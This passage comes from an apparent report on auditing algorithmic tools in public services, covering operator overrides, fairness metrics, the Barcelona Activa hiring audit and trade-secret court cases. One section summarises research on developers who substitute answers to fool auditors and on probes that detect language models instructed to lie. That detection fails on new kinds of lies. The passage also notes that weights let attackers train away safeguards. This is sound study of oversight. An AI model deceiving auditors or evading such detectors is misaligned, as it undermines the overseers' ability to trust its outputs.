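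The second study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts, and especially being able to correct them, help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use the controls. People who use the controls may be more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit. Many concepts in public services, such as whether a parent is cooperative, are also more like "time pressure" in a fraudulent email, which is harder to recognise than the stripes on a sparrow's chest.

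As with an override, the mistake will recur in the next case unless somebody collects the corrections and retrains the part of the model that detects concepts.

### Whether a little control makes people accept a tool

Letting users make changes may also affect whether they use a tool. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to predict the percentile ranks of high-school students on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model over their own judgment. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it.

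A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the limit on adjustments. When people couldn't change the model, 47 per cent chose it, compared with 71 per cent when the limit was 10 percentiles, 71 per cent when it was 5, and 68 per cent when it was 2.

Participants with some control made better predictions mainly because more of them used the model. In the second round of a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who chose the model unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted the predictions as much as they liked were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves were off by 24.5.

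Later experiments broadly support the effect on acceptance. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust the model, 73.9 per cent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 per cent of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, confirmed the original finding only in part. They found that people were more willing to use a model if they could choose its training algorithm, but not if they could change its inputs.

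Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, offered 292 people a choice between predictions from a model and equally accurate ones from another person. Letting participants adjust the predictions raised the share choosing the model by 7 percentage points, from 66 per cent. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and participants were least likely to correct those with the largest errors.

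Most of these participants changed a single output and left the model as it was, so the experiments tested a mild form of override. The participants also had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits on adjustments may not improve accuracy when people do have such information, as caseworkers often will. Letting people choose the model and its parameters is closer to real modification. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of business forecasting, reports that giving forecasters this choice can increase satisfaction and reduce later adjustments, and that people often avoid the worst options even if they miss the best one.

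Staff acceptance is a poor measure of whether a change was worth making. Staff might accept a faulty tool once it has a slider that moves each score by two points, even though the fault remains.

### From a complaint to a tested change

Operators who cannot change a tool still need a way to report faults and get an answer. In the housing case, a button beside the result could open a fault report with the decision record attached, and the caseworker could add a sentence such as "She's paid every four weeks, so she had two paydays in March." A named person at the agency would have to answer within, say, ten working days.

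That person first finds out where the fault is and how many people it affects. Suppose a search finds 212 similar refusals in months with two paydays. Caseworkers get a warning to check such cases by hand until the repair is ready. A lawyer confirms that the law does not require the calendar month. A rule writer drafts the three-month average, and colleagues replay 500 random old cases plus a set of unusual ones. The replay brings up the case of the father who lost his job, so the team limits the new rule to people paid every four weeks and runs the tests again.

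Someone who did not write the change then approves it. One office uses the new version for two weeks while keeping the old one ready, and the others follow if nothing goes wrong. The agency reopens the 212 refusals and tells the caseworker what came of her report. That message matters because staff who never hear back will probably stop reporting and may start entering whatever answers produce the result they want, as some Polish counsellors did. If only the vendor can edit the rule, all of this depends on a contract that requires the vendor to act in time.

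### The case against local changes

An office that edits its own copy of a tool may treat people differently than other offices do. With the two thresholds above, the same 700 cases would get a review in one town and none in another. A manager who is short of staff could raise the threshold to cut the workload, and the result would still appear in the files as a risk assessment. Poland's ministry did something similar nationally when it tuned its formula to put fixed shares of people in each profile.

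Local edits also weaken the evidence that a tool works. The vendor's test results apply only to the version it tested. If ten offices each make their own edits, there are ten versions, some with too few cases for a proper test. When an edited tool wrongly refuses somebody, the vendor and the agency can each blame the other's work.

These are good reasons to stop each office from changing the tool as it likes, but weaker reasons to stop an agency from making one tested change for every office. A ban on all changes would leave every known fault in place. Uniform settings can also treat people unequally. If a score of 30 per cent corresponds to a real risk of 20 per cent in one region and 35 per cent in another, a common threshold is harsher on people in the first region. Recalibration can remove that inequality. It would be sensible to let any operator propose a change and have the agency decide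 for all offices. Settings would differ locally only where local outcomes justify it and the agency publishes the differences.

### When a change makes the agency the provider

In the EU, an agency that changes a tool can become its legal provider. The agency then takes on the duties that the vendor would otherwise have, including the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists three ways an organisation can become the provider under Article 25: putting its name on a high-risk system, modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

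The modification has to be substantial. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos, this is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only retrained the tool on fresh data of the same kind, or lowered the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own configuration screen. That depends largely on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the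 paper's series, but the uncertainty comes from the Act's wording.

In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. It had published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, but those deal with which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that these guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

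A minor technical change can have the largest legal effect. If an agency licenses a general-purpose assistant and writes an instruction telling it to assess who is eligible for a benefit, the agency has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has changed only a page of text. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that prompts a general-purpose model to rank CVs, but finds the position less clear when staff only ask an assistant to summarise the CVs.

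According to the law firm Slaughter and May, high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the EU AI Act's new rules unless their design changes significantly. This gives agencies a reason to put off major repairs to exempt tools, although Article 111 ends the exemption in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly addresses this problem by letting manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan as part of the first marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the approved changes without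 a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). Other modifications can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The AI Act may allow something similar, because a change that the vendor planned in the first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. A vendor could declare, for example, that an agency may set the threshold anywhere between 15 and 19 on a 20-point scale. The agency would first have to rerun a set of reference cases, check the number of missed cases in each group, and restore the old threshold if that number exceeded an agreed limit. The agency could then probably adjust the threshold within that range without becoming the provider.

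Such a plan covers one tool and may miss its effects on others. In Schnurr's hospital, the recalibration that upset the ward alarms was part of a plan declared in advance. Vendors also choose how much to include in the first assessment. If they include too little, the agency may have to pay for a new assessment for each correction. A plan that includes too much may permit changes that nobody has properly tested. The agency has the most influence over that choice before it buys the tool.

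## Testing many cases, and how much access the tests need

In Barcelona Activa's vacancies with mid-range salaries, about 91 per cent of men and 93 per cent of women did not reach the shortlist. Because most applicants of both sexes were rejected, no single woman's file would have looked odd, and the gap appears only in a count of thousands of files.

No single case can show that a forecast is badly calibrated, for example that a 30 per cent risk should have been 20. Operators also see only a small share of the cases. If a rule misfires once in 300 cases, a caseworker who decides ten a day will see the fault about once every six weeks, and may well mistake it for a one-off.

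### Error rates and the disparate impact ratio

For a tool that flags cases for review, the false positive rate is the share of people it flags among those who do not need a review. The false negative rate is the share it misses among those who do. In the earlier threshold example, 500 of 10,000 cases needed a review.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1,100 ÷ 9,500 = 11.6% | 500 ÷ 9,500 = 5.3% |
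| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% |

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. With the looser threshold, the false positive rate is 11.6 per cent, but 73 per cent of the flags are wrong (1,100 of 1,500), because far more people need no review than need one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the false positive rate to an agency that cares about the share of wrong flags.

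Both error rates require somebody to know the right answer in each case. The disparate impact ratio requires only the results and each person's group:

ratio = selection rate of the group in question ÷ selection rate of the reference group

The reference group is usually the one that does best. American auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, following federal guidelines from 1978. According to Galdón-Clavell, neither EU nor Spanish law sets an equivalent threshold. The American threshold may soon lose its official status. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that the government dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July 2026, after the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that their framework was inconsistent with federal discrimination law. According to the National Law Review,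 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned a final rule for November to rescind them too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

The ratio also depends on which result the auditor counts. If a benefits tool approves 98 per cent of men and 96 per cent of women, the approval rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.98. The same tool refuses 2 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women, so a woman's risk of refusal is twice a man's.

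A tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose it has a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent in each of two towns, but more people in Town A need a review.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need a review | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of people flagged | 24% | 17% |
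| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |

The error rates are identical in both towns, but people in Town A are more likely to be flagged, and a flag in Town B is more likely to be wrong. Equalising either the share of people flagged or the share of flags that are wrong would normally make the error rates unequal. An agency should therefore choose its measure of fairness and explain its choice before the audit, because afterwards it can often find a measure that makes the tool look fair.

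### How many cases a test needs

If the true error rate is p, the rates in random samples of n cases scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. Setting that distance equal to the margin of error e that the agency will accept, and solving for n, gives a formula that *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* sets out for health surveys:

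n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

To estimate an error rate of about 10 per cent to within two percentage points, the agency needs 865 cases (3.8416 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02² = 864.4, rounded up). Halving the margin to one point quadruples the sample to 3,458. The formula requires a rough guess at the error rate. An agency with no idea can use 0.5, which gives the largest sample (2,401 for a two-point margin).

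The formula assumes that cases are independent. *A multicentre interventional study to assess blood-borne viral infections in Belgian prisons* used the same rate and margin for hepatitis C and calculated a sample size of 864 prisoners. The researchers then multiplied this by 1.5, because they were sampling from several prisons and people in the same prison tend to have more in common. A sample with several files from the same office or caseworker needs a similar correction.

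Only cases used to calculate the rate count towards the sample size. Estimating a false negative rate of 20 per cent to within five percentage points requires 246 people who needed a review. If 5 per cent of all cases need one, somebody has to examine about 4,900 randomly chosen files to find them.

Comparing groups takes even more data. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of tools that predict patients' risks, simulated a model whose detection rate for at-risk patients was five percentage points lower in one group than in another. A standard test found the gap 9 per cent of the time with 500 patients per group, and 73 per cent of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 patient groups in the study's own data had 8,000 members. The median size was 308, and the smallest group, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

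When a group is very small, even the rejection of every applicant in it proves little. Suppose a tool rejects 90 per cent of all applicants. By chance alone, it would reject all ten applicants from a group of ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The group would need at least 29 applicants, all rejected, for that probability to fall below the customary 5 per cent. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out limits of this kind for different group sizes and rejection rates.

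*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved, not as cleared. If someone suspects harm, the auditor should examine how the procedure works, which facts it uses and what staff do in practice. The vendor holds much of that evidence, so secrecy hinders audits of small groups more than audits of large ones.

### The audit of Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa's data are large enough for many of these comparisons. Eticas, which audits algorithms in use, carried out the audit as part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on fairness in recruitment. Galdón-Clavell divided the agency's process into seven stages and listed what anyone could check at each.

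| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends in its requirements | A procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes over the vacancy | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and filters | A record of the keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The matching logic, the vendor's test results and a record of the filters |
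| 5. Results | The platform returns some of the profiles | A list of the people it left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reads profiles and chooses | Written criteria and reasons |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

Across the roughly 497,000 pairings, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that the system would have passed an audit limited to overall selection rates, like the audits New York City requires for hiring tools. The overall equality is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many pairings, because few of them end in a hire and the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

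Differences appeared once the auditor split the shortlisting rates by salary.

| Salary of the vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

Women also did worse than men in full-time jobs (9.00 per cent against 11.87, a ratio of 0.758) but slightly better in part-time ones. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors.

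The mid-salary gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the data do not settle whether the true ratio is below 0.80. Even if all of the roughly 240,000 pairings for each sex had been in that salary band, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.77 to just over 0.80, and with fewer pairings it would be wider. The ratios 0.786 and 0.829 are better read as two similar disadvantages than as a fail and a pass. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that verdicts close to a pass mark can also change when fairness audits of the same models are rerun under different numerical settings. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed, but none of the other 43 did.

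Some of the audit's most striking ratios are based on little data. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist in 3.51 per cent of cases, compared with 11.89 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.295. The 3.51 per cent is about 10 of 285 entries, which appear to be pairings, so they may come from far fewer than 285 people. No non-binary candidate's details were passed on to an employer. But this happened in only about 0.5 per cent of cases for Spanish candidates, and at that rate a group of 285 would have no such cases about 23 per cent of the time.

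Compared with Spanish candidates, those from elsewhere in the EU had a shortlisting ratio of 0.565 and those from outside the EU had a ratio of 0.631. The paper puts the non-EU group at 242 people but reports that 0.077 per cent of them went on to employers. That would be less than one person, so at least one of these figures must use a different count. Galdón-Clavell calls the findings on non-binary and foreign candidates indicative, not conclusive.

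The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, shrinking from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period. That alone would have cut the gap to just over 3 points, so women's position relative to men improved too. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether practice had become fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies had changed. The paper recommends continuous monitoring. Organisations like Eticas could expect to be paid for that work, but the results support the recommendation, because audits in 2017 and 2022 would have found quite different gaps.

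### What the missing records and the withheld logic concealed

Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The audit also had no data on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so it could not compare equally qualified women and men. About 24 per cent of records lacked a gender and 14.5 per cent lacked a country of origin. The funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not cover privacy, governance or reliability.

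In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. Their share fell after the matching, which points towards the analysts' selection as the cause. However, TalentClue's undisclosed ranking may have determined whose profiles the analysts read first.

A log of filters and excluded profiles would have let Barcelona Activa find the stage at which women dropped out, without any disclosure from the vendor. The agency could have checked, for example, whether analysts had filtered by sex, or whether people aged 55 and over (15.6 per cent of the city's labour force) were in the database but never in the results. But it would have needed the vendor's help to learn why the platform selected one profile over another once both had passed the filters.

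If its contract allows, the agency could also run paired tests on the platform, using invented profiles that differ only in sex. A consistent difference in their rankings would show that the platform responds to sex, although not how. The test would examine only the current version of TalentClue, not the one that produced the results from 2017 to 2022. It could also miss indirect effects, because real women's profiles differ from men's in more than the sex field. A career break, for example, might lower a ranking even if the platform ignores sex.

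### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

The value of a black-box test depends on the inputs the auditor chooses. Casper and colleagues argue that no auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. The tests are especially likely to miss faults that only unusual inputs trigger. They also don't let auditors examine the parts of a system separately. For example, if a chatbot refuses a harmful request, auditors can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer.

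Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A poor audit may then do more harm than no audit, because it gives the public and regulators unjustified confidence.

White-box access gives auditors other ways to search for failures. They can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the result, and use this to construct, rather than guess, an input that makes the system fail. They can fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. They can also examine what information its internal activity contains. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users' political views. A thousand neutral answers would be some reassurance, but it would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative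 or liberal, because the model could hardly adapt its answers to a difference it did not represent.

Companies have argued the opposite. While lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there will "always be better methods" of verifying performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated. However, their own paper reviews techniques and does not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

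### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. For each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, how many queries or examples it had, and how much of the audited model it could see. They ran every combination 64 times.

The audited models were also neural networks, which process an input in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Further levels added the raw score behind the answer, or word probabilities for a language model, and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

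In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups' average results. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on invented data, giving some large gaps and others small ones, and let the probe see between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

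An agency usually has far more than 100 cases. With 50 people from each group, the margin of error on a gap in selection rates can be as large as 20 percentage points, but with 5,000 from each it is at most about 2. Old case files are more useful than the model's weights for measuring this gap.

The manipulation task tested Casper and colleagues' worry about dishonest developers. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar case that had received the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A score of 0.5 meant the probe did no better than chance, and 1 meant it always ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one.

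A probe given only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average across all settings, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The total is about 0.69, so detection was far from reliable even with access to every layer. However, the average includes settings where the probe learned from only one query per model, and performance improved with more queries, up to about 100. The cheating was clumsier and easier to catch in an earlier version, where the researchers did not match the substitute's confidence and the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

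The lie-detection task used four open-weights language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models received instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. This table uses the same 0.5-to-1 scale and shows results for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

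| What the probe could see | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Detection was better with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer than with 3,000 examples and no access to it. Access to deeper layers added little. Logistic regression did about as well as the neural probes in almost every case, so an auditor with access to that one layer would not need much computing power.

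The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge of an answer and choosing a wrong option when the user had stated a harmful purpose. On the wrong-option lies, the detectors for two of the three models tested did no better than guessing. Training on more examples made detectors that used hidden layers slightly worse on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these detectors had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for some other reason.

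An agency should therefore not rely on a lie detector unless someone has tested it on the kind of deception the agency fears. Such a detector would probably also miss mistakes that involve no deception, like the wrong deadline in the housing letter.

These results support Casper and colleagues' position on manipulated answers and, with the caveat about new lies, on deception, but are closer to Google's position on measuring gaps between groups. They leave much of the case for white-box access untested, because the probes did not involve constructing difficult inputs, retraining the models or reading documentation. The fairness and manipulation tasks also used tiny models with five inputs each, and a better method might get more out of the same access. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, since more of one can sometimes replace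 another.

### What an agency can test for itself

Whether an agency needs the vendor depends on the question it is asking.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Can the agency answer it without the vendor's secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups get different results? | Past results and each person's group | Yes, if the groups are large enough |
| How often is the tool wrong? | A random sample of cases that somebody has reviewed | Yes, where a reviewer can establish the right answer |
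| Does the result change if only the age changes? | Permission to submit test cases | Yes, for the current version |
| At which stage does a gap open? | Logs of searches, filters, exclusions and staff decisions | Yes, if it kept them |
| Why does the model treat two people differently? | Weights, code and training data | Usually not |
| Are the answers in an audit genuine? | Logs from ordinary use, and ideally the model's internals | Only in part |
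| Is a language model lying? | A hidden layer and examples of the relevant kind of lie | Only if it can see inside the model |

An agency with good records can therefore answer several of these questions even if the vendor discloses nothing. It may also notice faults the vendor has missed. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people outside a company often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. If the agency finds a gap, it can stop using the tool or demand a repair before anyone knows the cause.

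Finding the cause of a gap in the results is harder, because it could come from the training data, a badly chosen factor or an error in the code, and each needs a different repair. The agency can rule out some explanations by changing one input at a time, but a complex model may respond to combinations that nobody thinks to try. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that an outside investigator with black-box access cannot investigate further without the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

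The agency can make manipulation harder without that cooperation. It can mix test cases into its ordinary work so that the vendor does not know which ones they are. It can also resubmit old cases to the same version during an audit and compare the answers with those it logged at the time. For a rule program or a risk score with fixed inputs and settings, the vendor would need to explain any mismatch. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the agency would have to compare many repeated answers. Matching answers would still not prove the vendor's honesty, because it could replay stored answers to old cases and manipulate only the answers to new ones.

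## What vendors keep secret, and what courts have ordered disclosed

An agency that finds a gap in its own records usually has to ask the vendor what caused it. The vendor may decline to hand over any of the following.

| What the vendor withholds | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Source code | Compare a rule program line by line with the law, or rerun an old release |
| Weights | Recalculate a risk score, or look inside a language model for signs of deception |
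| Training data | Find out whether a bias came from historical records, or whether the model had already seen the test cases |
| The vendor's test results | See which groups the vendor tested and which faults it already knew about |
| System instructions | Tell whether the vendor's standing instructions or the agency's own caused a language model's mistake |
| Raw reasoning text | Look for the step where a mistake came in, or check the vendor's summary against the original |

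The type of tool determines which refusal hurts most. For the invented housing program, the source code and settings would show that the income period is the calendar month. With a logistic regression, the short list of weights matters more than the code around it. With a language model, the vendor's standing instructions may be only a few pages of ordinary prose but could explain many everyday mistakes. Companies that release open-weights models usually still withhold the training data.

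### The legal grounds for secrecy

A vendor can claim any of the six items as a trade secret. The owner can sue people who obtain or disclose the secret unlawfully, but not a competitor who works out the same method independently. Nobody registers a trade secret, so the claim often goes untested until someone challenges it in court. Protection ends once the information is public, so vendors resist even a single disclosure.

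Copyright protects source code as a text. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the software company SAS, that copyright does not protect what a program does. An auditor who reads the code and reports that it counts income by calendar month is therefore disclosing something that copyright does not protect. Copyright also covers published books, so it does not in itself give a right to secrecy.

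A contract's confidentiality clause binds only the parties, but it can cover far more than trade secrets. If it covers all information about the product's performance, an agency that measures the tool's error rate may be unable to publish it or even show it to another agency considering the same purchase.

Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies, with exemptions for commercial information. The leading American case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop had taken in food stamps. Since 1974, federal courts had mostly treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court voted six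 to three to drop the competitive-harm test. Commercial information is now exempt at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

This strengthens confidentiality clauses. For example, a federal agency may hold a vendor's table of error rates by ethnic group. If the vendor never publishes such tables and the contract promises confidentiality, the agency has a good argument for refusing a journalist's request, even if no rival could profit from the table. The argument could still fail, because a 2016 amendment also requires federal agencies to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about what counts as harm here. The ruling also interprets only the federal law, while most American caseworkers and police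 officers work for states, counties and cities, which have their own records laws. And a request normally covers only records that an agency holds or controls, so model weights on a vendor's server may be unavailable even if no exemption applies.

Governments also withhold material because it might help attackers. This reason does not depend on commercial interests, so an agency can give it for software it owns.

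### The vendors' case

The commercial value of a risk score may lie in just thirty weights. The vendor may have spent years cleaning data and testing factors to arrive at them, but a competitor who saw them could copy them in minutes and underbid the vendor in the next tender. A court could not undo the disclosure. If agencies insisted on publication, some vendors would raise their prices and others would stop selling to the public sector, leaving agencies with fewer tools.

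A competitor can partly copy a language model without a leak, by training another model on its outputs. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done this with its models. Reasoning text is particularly useful for copying because it contains the steps as well as the answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning text. Auditors' and vendors' interests also conflict over word probabilities, which improved the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested but give someone copying the model more information per question.

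Disclosure can also help people cheat. If a fraud check sends every claim above €5,000 to an investigator, a cheat who knows the limit will claim €4,950. The check also deters people who don't know whether it would catch them.

An attacker who can read a program's code can search it for weaknesses without making the failed attempts that would alert its owner. An attacker who has a language model's weights can train away its safeguards and run the altered copy where the vendor cannot switch it off.

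These are serious arguments against publication, but they are much weaker against disclosure to an auditor or regulator who has a duty of confidentiality and no product to sell. They also apply more strongly to some of the six items than to others. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build the tool from a table of error rates by group. The table may help the competitor's sales staff, but buyers should be able to compare products.

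Whether disclosure would help people cheat depends on what the tool checks. An applicant who learns that the income limit is €1,400 and earns €1,390 has not cheated, because she qualifies. Eligibility rules are normally published in law anyway. People cannot easily change their age or nationality to avoid a fraud check, so hiding a tool's use of such facts mainly protects the agency from complaints about discrimination. The concern about cheating is valid for thresholds and for facts that a claimant can invent.

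### A sentence that relied on a secret score

Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court's pre-sentence report included his scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Northpointe, the vendor, treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the information used to sentence him was accurate.

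In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the inputs to the scores because they came from public records and his own questionnaire answers. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings in each report that contains them. One warning is that the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of how it calculates the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

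The reasoning about inputs is weak. Harald, the fictional waiter, could confirm every fact in his file and still not know that a gap in employment counted 0.9 points against him, or whether it should have. The warnings tell a judge that the score may be unreliable but give her no way to find out how unreliable, so she might reasonably ignore the score or carry on as before. The judges who wrote the rules also struggled to learn how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson noted in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and had got few answers.

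### Teachers who could not check their ratings

The Houston school district used software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and used these scores in decisions about dismissal. SAS kept the equations and source code secret from both the teachers and the district, which did not verify the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores from the information available to them.

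Correcting a mistake was difficult even for the district. The software estimated all the teachers' scores together, so correcting one could change the others, and the district would not rerun the analysis for a single teacher. An error in one teacher's data could therefore affect the score of another teacher who had no way of knowing about it.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' constitutional claims but let one go to trial because the teachers had a protected interest in their jobs and no meaningful way to check the algorithm's scores. The judge did not think they had a right to see the vendor's trade secrets. In the judge's view, if a public employer bases dismissals on an algorithm too secret for a fair procedure, the remedy is to end the policy while keeping the trade secret protected.

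The case settled later that year, before trial. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Other courts need not follow this outcome, because it was a settlement after a preliminary ruling by one trial court. The approach is still useful because an agency cannot defeat it by citing the vendor's rights. SAS could keep its code secret, and the district could still dismiss teachers, but not on the basis of those scores. The remedy works less well when the agency has no practical alternative to the tool, or when the tool is only one of several influences on a decision, as the Wisconsin court thought COMPAS was.

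### An explanation for a refused phone contract

European law entitles individuals to more information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her the required information, and another asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

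According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its February 2025 ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

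This is close to a counterfactual explanation, like the one about the two-day delay in the housing case. The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard, and it is unclear whether an estimate made afterwards, such as a Shapley value, would meet it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the competent data protection authority or court. That body then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. It may still protect the secret in a particular case, but national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

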